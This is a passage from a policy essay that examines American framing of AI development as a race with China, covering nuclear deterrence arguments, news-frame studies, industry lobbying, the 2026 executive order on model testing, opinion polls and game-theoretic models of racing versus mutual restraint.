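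Fearon's main point is about nuclear weapons, which make North Korea quite secure against invasion even though it has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. To take that security away from a country such as China, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of its nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, because nobody could rehearse the whole attack. China could meanwhile add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find ways to deliver bombs without missiles. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where the side that cares more may be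 willing to risk more.

He does allow that a country with much better targeting or hacking might win a limited war over territory, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where AI could help the attacker. He also concedes that he has no answer if AGI can control the minds of a country's leaders. Some of his confidence comes from setting aside abilities like that, which believers in superintelligence would not do. Still, those believers need to explain how a lead in AI would defeat a country that can destroy several American cities, beyond saying that the AI will be very clever.

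The American nuclear monopoly was the closest thing the Cold War had to a decisive first-mover advantage. It lasted four years and did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could make a lead in military AI permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. The Commission's recommendation covers how to acquire AGI but not what the United States would do to China afterwards.

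A side that led the race but lost control of its AI would not have won in any useful sense. Arbel and Tokson call it "collective suicide with extra steps" to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe.

Even a false belief in a decisive advantage could cause a war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in his chapter that a government might feel it had to strike first if a rival seemed close to making that government's nuclear weapons useless.

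In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel (2025) argues for seeking a large lead for reasons that don't depend on AGI. He compares the contest to both the nuclear and the space race, and expects China to cooperate very little on issues such as autonomous weapons and genetic engineering. He argues that if the two countries were nearly equal, they would abandon their standards to get ahead, so the United States should aim for decisive technical superiority. A mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues, included in Hatz's review, gives some support to this argument because closely matched competitors are also especially dangerous in the model. But trying to pull ahead makes people safer only if the other side falls behind. If it speeds up instead, both countries will move faster and still be close together.

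### Competing, winning and hurrying

People who call AI a race may mean that the countries are competing, that only one of them can gain, or that the faster one will win. These claims don't depend on each other. In chess without a clock, only one player can win, but speed doesn't matter. When countries hurried to make COVID-19 vaccines, speed mattered, but one country's success didn't harm the others.

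The United States and China are competing. Their companies want the same customers, their armed forces plan for a possible war with each other, and both governments have policies to strengthen their AI industries. Edelman thinks that, if anything, a race is built more deeply into Chinese politics and economics than into American ones. He sees the American version more as a justification for policies that people already favoured.

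It is much less true that only one country can gain from AI. As Bhide argues, a breakthrough abroad need not make a country poorer. But prestige is zero-sum, and so is control of a particular piece of territory. Military power is in between, because one side's advantage can leave both worse off if the other responds. Both countries would also lose if AI helped terrorists make biological weapons, and Fearon thinks this gives them a strong reason to cooperate.

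The claim about speed has the most direct effect on policy. According to Arbel and Tokson, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, said military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". He added that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning those from AI that does not reliably do what people want. Speed matters in some parts of the contest, such as finding a weakness in a computer network before the enemy repairs it. In the interview with Rodriguez, however, Scharre describes the military competition mainly as a contest to adopt AI, which depends on how well a large organisation can change its habits.

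Hurrying can also delay what a government wants. The American armed forces were under pressure to keep to a schedule when they developed the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Scharre reports that they carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, makes the best case for speed in the RAND collection. She argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI, when governments don't know what their rivals have and may guess wrongly. A faster and more open race, she says, would shorten that period. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps' argument also depends on openness, but countries that believe the winner will dominate the loser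 have little reason to show each other their progress.

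## Who used race language, for what ends, and whether it persuaded the public

American writers were already describing AI as a contest in 2015, the year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Since then technology companies, military suppliers and officials have cited a race with China to argue for contracts, for and against export controls, and against regulation at home. Leading politicians in both parties also use race language, but the public seems to have accepted only part of it.

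### How common the language was

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, have twice counted race language in the news. The larger study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American sources published between 2012 and 2020. It found 125,567 that mentioned AI and checked them for four *frames*, or ways of presenting a subject. An article was counted as using the competition frame if a term such as "Sputnik", "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

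The researchers recorded 1,702 uses of the competition frame. The other frames presented AI as a threat to jobs (688 uses), an economic gold rush (670) and a source of killer robots (480). In 2020 alone, the competition frame appeared 728 times, about as often as the other three combined, but this was only 1.3 percent of the year's AI articles. Most writing about AI was material such as financial news and product advertisements, and used none of the four frames.

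The competition frame was used more often because coverage of AI grew, but its share of AI articles peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled off. The peak came before both AlphaGo and the Chinese plan, so neither can explain it. The campaign to ban autonomous weapons, which was especially active that year, may be part of the explanation. The killer robots frame also peaked in 2015, at almost the same level. Some of the people who wrote about an "arms race" were trying to prevent one.

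The study has several weaknesses as a measure of race framing. A keyword search can't distinguish a contest between the United States and China from one between Google and Amazon, and the study counted both by design. Articles using the competition frame mentioned Google more than any other organisation. More than a fifth of the 1,702 uses came from PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, and the database left out *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*.

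The search may also have missed about half of the articles it was looking for. When the researchers read a sample of 250 articles, they found six that the search should have caught. They considered this number low, but it is 2.4 percent of the sample, and the search had found a frame in only 2.6 percent of all AI articles. The sample is too small for a precise correction, so the totals are best treated as rough. They also stop in 2020, before ChatGPT, the widened export controls and DeepSeek.

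An earlier study from CSET, *Mainframes* (2020), covered far fewer articles but examined why writers and speakers used the competition frame. It drew on more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*, and sorted uses of the frame into explanation, motivation (arguing for a change) and criticism of the frame itself. Explanation was the most common, but the other two were growing. The Americans who most often used the frame as motivation came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, the French and Russian governments used it this way most often.

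Word counts also leave out what the words imply about Chinese people. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a 2024 article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, Kerry McInerney examined anti-Chinese racial rhetoric in talk of an AI arms race. The title refers to the "yellow peril", the old racist idea that East Asians threaten the West. Comparisons with the Soviet Union do not usually carry this meaning. Americans may have good reasons to fear the Chinese government, but those reasons do not apply to a Chinese graduate student in California.

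### Selling to the government

Much of what is known about companies' use of race language comes from *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, and from *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a companion article one of the four wrote for Transformer, an AI policy publication. Transformer's main funder is a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The article discloses that the foundation also paid for CSET, some of RAND's work, and fellowships that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies, so Transformer is not a neutral observer of the people it describes.

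In one of the earliest cases, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to *The New Yorker*. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Thomas Lanphier of Convair had made a similar approach to the CIA in 1958, with his claim about extra Soviet missile tests. In both cases the officials could at least compare the story with their own intelligence, which newspaper readers could not do.

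Military suppliers made the argument publicly. After China published its 2017 plan, the defence contractor Booz Allen and CSIS, a Washington think tank, sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Palantir's chief executive said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. The company won contracts worth up to $10 billion during the same period.

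The armed forces had their own reasons to want better software, so these contracts don't show that talk of a race won the business. But the companies had a clear interest in persuading officials that China was spending more. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". A code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

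The most influential document may have been the 2021 report of Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, many of whose members came from the technology industry. The commission said that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with commercial AI companies, and for tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment.

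The government greatly widened its export controls the following year. WIRED traced much of the work to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, who had also worked for Schmidt's commission. CSET's own researchers had warned in 2020 that the idea of an AI arms race "obscures more than it reveals" and could lead great powers to neglect safety. CSET thus studied the risks of race language and also trained some of the officials who acted on the rivalry. Someone can consistently want to limit China's supply of chips and dislike the phrase "arms race", but people outside the government, especially in Beijing, would have noticed the export controls more than the warnings about language.

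### Arguing against regulation

Companies also cited Chinese competition when politicians proposed to regulate them. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. Asked about rules for technologies such as facial recognition, Zuckerberg, who had hoped in 2016 to bring Facebook to China, warned that if rules restricted American innovation, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

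By the time Congress turned to ChatGPT, citing competition with China to oppose AI rules had become routine. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper on this argument, notes that the technology industry's leading trade group made it at a Senate hearing in 2023. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds that industry witnesses at the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024 often appealed to national rivalry. They linked lightly regulated AI to American values, and several senators then did the same.

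One speaker at those hearings cautioned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". The usual warning is almost the reverse, that American rules would hold back American companies while Chinese companies did as they liked. Opponents of regulation can call it authoritarian if China regulates AI and a handicap if China doesn't, so their argument can't depend much on facts about China.

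In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of powerful models to test them for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Andreessen had already written, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk from AI. The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. The China argument was one of several pressures on the bill, and it's hard to say whether it made a difference.

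The following year OpenAI sent the Trump administration its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. The document mentioned China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, invoked it in support of every proposal, from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules for training data. Competition with China may justify building more data centres, but it less obviously justifies taking away authors' control of their books, even though China may well be training models on those books without permission.

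By then, political groups were also using the argument in advertising and election campaigns. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group with funding from Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China while its chief executive argued against a "patchwork" of state laws. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* describes a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to present China as a technological threat. It also describes a theory that Chinese propaganda was partly behind local opposition to data centres. Experts told Semafor that this was far-fetched and that Chinese state media usually amplify arguments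 Americans are already having.

### The executive order of May 2026

The clearest recent example of the argument's use is an executive order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026. Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos model because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Officials then spent weeks negotiating a process for testing such models before release.

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, judged a leaked draft to be very mild. Most of it dealt with improving the government's own computer security. Companies could choose to give agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, and the National Security Agency would lead in deciding which models qualified. The draft stated that it did not authorise any compulsory licence. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the arrangement, according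 to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, had phoned Trump that morning and warned that voluntary testing could become a licensing system in practice, slow American companies down and give China the lead. After attending briefings on the order earlier that week, Sacks had reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced models, also spoke to Trump before the delay.

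Trump gave China as the reason for calling off the order to rein in AI. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Schmidt and Wang had asked the government to act because China was overtaking the United States or soon would, while Trump declined to act because the United States was ahead. The race is a more flexible comparison than Kennedy's missile gap. A runner has a reason to hurry whether ahead or behind, but Kennedy's argument would have failed if the Soviet Union had turned out to be behind.

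Trump may have cited China to justify a decision he already wanted to make for other reasons. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said that the president "just hates regulation" and that only "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, had wanted the order. Semafor reported that the industry's push worked because it found allies among economic officials and the vice president's staff.

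The victory was also brief, since the opponents delayed the order by only 12 days. The version that the White House released on 2 June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech* (Cameron, 2026). That maximum was a third of what the draft had proposed. Nobody has shown how much of the change was due to talk of China.

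### The same race, opposite policies on chips

People who agreed that the United States had to beat China took opposite positions on selling it chips. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted tighter export controls and warned that China could overtake the United States "economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay he described an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to the best chips. Authoritarian countries could then become more democratic and share the economic benefits, or face the entente's much stronger armed forces.

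Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed tighter controls. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a stronger reason to make its own. He defines winning the race as the world using American technology instead of China's.

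Amodei was talking about a race to AGI, and Sacks about a race for the largest share of the market. Selling a chip to China helps a rival get closer to AGI, but it also adds to the United States' market share. Restricting sales therefore makes sense for Amodei's goal and allowing them makes sense for Sacks's, and the word "race" doesn't help anyone choose between the two policies.

The Biden administration mostly worried about AGI. In January 2025 two Axios journalists reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had "come back to China". Trump's advisers mostly wanted market share, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Both groups talked about winning the race, so officials could reverse much of a policy without changing the slogan. Perhaps the slogan has lasted because politicians who want to sell chips to China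 and politicians who want to ban the sales can both use it.

Race language doesn't always favour companies that want less regulation. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, belonged to the group in the administration that reportedly took the dangers of frontier models seriously and wanted Trump to sign the May order. But he also wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard.

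### Belief and self-interest

Most of these people stood to gain if others believed them. Scale and Palantir sold to the armed forces, Nvidia wanted customers in China, and Meta preferred fewer rules. Anthropic would face weaker competition if Chinese companies had fewer chips. *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, concludes that the story of a struggle with China conveniently shields the industry from efforts to limit its power. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it is an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done.

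Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the survival of the free world depended on reaching superintelligence before the Chinese Communist Party. He called for a trillion-dollar programme of new data centres and power supplies, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. According to Jacobin, the fund grew to $45 billion before it collapsed in July 2026. Aschenbrenner was probably both promoting his investments and betting on what he believed, and his financial interest does not in itself make his argument false.

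Better evidence of sincerity comes from people who support policies that would cost them money. Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the May order, although early government access could have delayed their products. By September, Altman and Amodei were saying that they wanted to slow the pace of AI development. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump refused because he saw AI as a contest with China in which the United States had to stay dominant. He and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving, and a coordinated slowdown might indeed protect companies that are already ahead. Trump nevertheless agreed with both men about China. Altman had once warned officials about a Chinese AGI project, and Amodei had written that China must not get there first.

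Zuckerberg's position changed less. In August 2026 he was still calling for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes this line alongside Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Claims about the race can also create some of the evidence for it. Liu and Widder described in 2026 how claims about AI and spending on AI justify each other. This doesn't require anyone to lie. An executive says that AI will decide which country leads the world, so investors and governments spend heavily on it. Other people see the spending and reasonably conclude that something very important must be at stake, which makes the claim easier to believe and the next request for money easier to grant.

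Rivalry makes race language harder to abandon because each country can point to the other's investment. Wang cited Chinese spending to a House subcommittee, and Chinese officials can now cite American data centres. In a review of writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks find that governments and policy experts drive the idea largely by treating AI as a matter of national security. Critics cited in the review object that this promotes the commercial interests of technology companies and defence contractors.

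At least one anecdote suggests that Chinese listeners pay attention to race language. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens with a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant pointed out that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is only one remark, but American officials would probably react in much the same way to a Chinese plan that began with those words.

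### An experiment on arms-race messages

A warning that persuades a president or senator may not persuade voters. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) used a June 2018 survey of 2,000 adults to test how Americans respond to arguments about an AI arms race.

Every respondent first read the same short text. It said that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, and that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for purposes such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda. The researchers then divided the respondents at random. A control group read nothing more, and the others read one of three short news articles:

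- The nationalist article said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The risk article said that an arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common humanity article gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

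Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Cooperation could include joint research or common safety standards.

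On average, respondents weakly supported both more military AI and cooperation. The correlation between the answers was only -0.05, so support for one barely predicted support for the other. Respondents mostly did not treat the two as alternatives, although politicians often present them that way.

The nationalist article and the one that quoted Hawking had little effect on either answer. The article that quoted Musk reduced agreement with military investment, by 27 percent according to Zhang and Dafoe, and made people more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that anyone warning about an arms race needs to explain this trade-off.

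That conclusion is uncertain, because the Musk and Hawking articles gave much the same warning but only Musk's had a detectable effect. Musk may have been the more persuasive messenger in 2018, or the appeal to humanity in the Hawking article may have distracted readers from the danger of war. The result could also be due to chance. The study tested three articles against two statements, which gave six effects to estimate. If none of the articles had any effect, there would still be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one estimate would pass the usual statistical test.

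A larger problem for studying race framing is that the control group had also read about an arms race, and both statements mentioned one. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an extra argument on people who have just heard from "leading analysts" that a race is under way. Measuring the effect of the race idea by itself would have required a group that read about American and Chinese AI with no mention of a contest, and questions that didn't mention one either. The weak effect of the nationalist article might mean that Americans are hard to persuade, or that the opening text had already persuaded them.

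Zhang and Dafoe also asked respondents how likely cooperation with China was on each of five problems. On average, respondents put the likelihood highest, at 48 percent, for making AI systems share human values, and lowest, at 40 percent, for preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties. Even after reading that an arms race was beginning, people evidently still thought cooperation was possible.

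### What the polls show

Pollsters have since worded their questions about the race in ways that favour different answers. The table gives the exact choice they offered respondents where the wording matters. The Future of Life Institute figure comes from Kahn.

| Date | Pollster or sponsor | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious approach to AI | A "careful controlled approach" or moving "as fast as possible" to be first to extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred the careful approach |
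| May 2026 | Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI | Government safety testing of AI models before release | 79% of Republican voters in favour |
| June 2026 | Pew Research Center, which takes no position on policy | How important it is for the United States to lead the world in developing AI | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |

The AI Policy Institute's question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so respondents who were worried about China had a reason to choose it. The result, which *Time* published in July 2024, shows that voters in both parties could accept caution as a form of national security, but not that they would choose it if they expected China to gain a lasting lead as a result.

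The Future of Life Institute's poll covered only Republican voters, and 87 percent of them also wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. Kahn does not report a question that set testing against the race with China, and safety testing may be more popular when voters aren't told of any drawbacks. Still, the results, released the day after Trump postponed the order, suggest that he was not responding to demand from Republican voters. That same week, Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and more than 60 other supporters of the president had asked for compulsory testing.

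Of these polls, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults, best measures the appeal of the race itself. Most people thought American leadership in AI was at least somewhat important, but fewer than half thought it was very important. Among people aged 65 or over, some of whom remember Sputnik, 56 percent called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

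Journalists and politicians may have helped persuade many of Pew's respondents that China is ahead in AI, but the impression isn't new. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked some people to rate China's AI research and others to rate American AI research. In the first group, 52 percent rated it above average or best in the world, compared with 46 percent in the second. The Pew survey used different questions, so the two surveys don't measure how much opinion has changed.

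Pew's figures show little sign of a Sputnik moment. Many Americans seem to have accepted that the United States is losing the AI race without concluding that it must win. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43 to 30 percent) but much less likely to think American leadership very important (34 to 54 percent). Women were also more likely than men to think China was ahead and less likely to care strongly about leading. These are differences between groups, and individuals within each group may reason differently.

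Leading politicians in the two parties are closer together. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and in the same passage asked for safeguards. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China" (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). Altman, who was testifying, asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down". When Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion of AI's dangers with two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The polls give little sign that voters had demanded this agreement or would punish a politician who broke from it.

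## What the comparisons implied about China's attitude to risk

Most American voters did not seem to think it vital to win an AI race. Many people who influenced policy, however, held a more specific belief, that China would build advanced AI without slowing down to make it safe. If they were right, American caution would achieve very little. Cold War comparisons lead to this belief in four steps:

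1. China is to the United States today what the Soviet Union was in the Cold War.
2. A Cold War rival wants victory above all else.
3. China will therefore not slow down for safety.
4. American caution only hands China the lead.

### Who took each step

Marc Andreessen made most of the argument in June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that the critic Alan Jacobs has republished with sceptical notes. Andreessen wrote that China's Communist Party saw AI as a means of controlling its population, "full stop", and meant to spread its system abroad through 5G networks, loans and apps such as TikTok. He proposed the strategy that he said President Ronald Reagan had used to win "the first Cold War", which Fortune (2023) quoted him as summarising as "We win, they lose." He therefore wanted American companies to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can". Two years later he said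 on a podcast that the contest with China was becoming equivalent to the one with the Soviet Union, according to Awesome Capital's *Andreessen 'Cold War' Warn* (2025).

David Sacks made the most direct claim that China would not hold back its AI companies. In January 2025, on the day DeepSeek's R1 pulled down American share prices, he defended Trump's decision to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI. According to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, Sacks wrote that the order had held American companies back "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" In a longer statement that week, quoted by the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2025), he said China was "going to basically win this race" if the United States hamstrung its companies. But China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies,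 as Meyer (2025) pointed out at the time in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*.

Sacks kept to this argument as circumstances changed. In January 2026 he blamed "pessimism" for putting the American lead at risk (Bove 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). He responded to Kimi K3 in much the same way that July.

People have also used the fourth step against proposals much stricter than Biden's order. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plans for superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*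 (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes this reply as typical of the criticism. But the statement had not asked the United States to stop alone, so the objection works only if the third step is right and China would refuse to join.

### Ignoring risk, or being unable to stop

Sacks said that China would not restrain its companies. Others who wanted the United States to stay ahead said instead that neither country could trust the other to stop. The two claims lead to similar slogans, but different evidence would refute them.

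Leopold Aschenbrenner made the second claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He took the dangers of AI seriously and thought the leading country might need to pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure its AI was safe. He also wrote that he did "not know the intentions" of the Chinese Communist Party. Yet he called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that any government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Each side would therefore be tempted to break the treaty in secret and would expect the other to do the same. The argument applies to Washington as much as to Beijing and doesn't depend on anyone in China being careless.

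Aschenbrenner added that China might get ahead if it was willing to be less cautious. He also listed reasons to fear a Chinese victory, including mass surveillance, the detention of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong. These are good reasons not to want the Party to control superintelligence, but they are much weaker evidence that it would be careless about losing control of it. A government so determined to keep control might be especially wary of a machine that could escape it. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the Party might decide that AI threatened its rule and stifle it with regulation, though he "wouldn't count on it".

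*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, is closer to Aschenbrenner than to Sacks on this point. It rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that are meant to trigger a pause. Without a way to check, each side would fear that the other was working in secret and carry on. But the three also expect China to sabotage an American project to build superintelligence, partly out of fear that the Americans might lose control of it.

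Andreessen doesn't fit either group. He called fear of AI catastrophe the belief of a cult, so he would presumably have opposed slowing down even if China had no AI companies.

Proof that Chinese leaders worried about AI would seriously weaken Sacks's argument, but Aschenbrenner could accept that proof and still expect a race. Changing his mind would require showing that each country could detect cheating early enough to respond, or that a few months' lead mattered less than he thought.

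### A small game

A simple game shows how much assumptions about China matter. In the game, the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. The table gives two possible sets of payoffs for the United States, with higher numbers being better. China's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| Outcome | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| The United States races alone | 4 | 3 |
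| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| China races alone | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of payoffs, the United States should race no matter what China does. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if China races, it gets 1 instead of 0. China reasons in the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. American officials in this position would gain nothing from studying Chinese intentions, because nothing they learned would change their choice.

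In the second set, holding back together is worth more than racing alone, perhaps because a country that raced alone could still lose control of its AI. The best choice for the United States now depends on how likely China is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is greater than one half. This kind of game is called a *trust dilemma*. Both countries would most like to hold back together, but each will race if it thinks the other probably will.

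The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. People who rely on the Cold War comparison take both the payoffs and the probability from it. If a rival wants victory above all, winning alone must be worth more to it than mutual restraint, as in the first set. Someone who prefers the second set may still decide to race if they conclude from what they remember of the Soviet Union that China is less than 50 percent likely to hold back.

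*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds in the same assumption with more elaborate mathematics. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient" greater than zero. If safety work slows a country down, the country loses security by doing it alone, so both countries will do too little. The formula has no term for a disaster that harms everyone. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while uncontrolled AI is a future one. Some leaders may well think this way, but the formula assumes that all of them do.

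*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In its example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and being left behind 0. (The paper's table seems to swap the 2 and the 0, which would contradict its explanation.) With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other side will hold back. The worse a race would be for everyone, the less the two sides need to trust each other to make an agreement work, so inspections would not have to be perfect.

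The comparisons also explain how a government could knowingly gamble with human survival. Suppose Americans think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, but that holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build it and either lose control or dominate them, which they consider equally bad. A government that cared only about its country's survival would go ahead. If it guessed that the risk from China was only 5 percent, it would hold back.

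A more detailed model by Roussel and colleagues assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. It also includes how far apart the countries are in the race, how much the winner gains and how uncertain everyone is about whether superintelligence is possible. The most important variable is how bad leaders believe an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. If they think it would be bad enough, each country does best to pause, even without trusting the other. If they think it would be tolerable, both race, especially when they are nearly level.

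Sacks's warning matches another of the model's outcomes, in which the leading country pauses out of fear and the country behind races to overtake it. This can happen only if the country behind considers the risk of racing small enough. The model can't show what Chinese leaders believe. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which wants a moratorium.

### What the Cold War rivals agreed on

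The second step, that a Cold War rival wants victory above all, is a claim about history. Soviet leaders took enormous risks to gain an advantage, as when Khrushchev put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. But they also made agreements with the United States that limited the dangers to both countries.

The United States and the Soviet Union reached two agreements within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline between Washington and Moscow so that leaders could communicate quickly in a crisis. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviet Union accepted both agreements although it was far behind in long-range missiles, which is evidence against the idea that a country that is behind always hurries.

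The treaty left out underground tests, which were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. The Americans wanted inspections on Soviet territory, but the Soviets suspected that inspectors would spy. Katzke and Futerman describe how the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain such failures in general. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating without learning how to attack the country they are inspecting, and often no arrangement allows both. Testing continued underground, so the treaty did more to reduce radioactive fallout than to slow the arms race.

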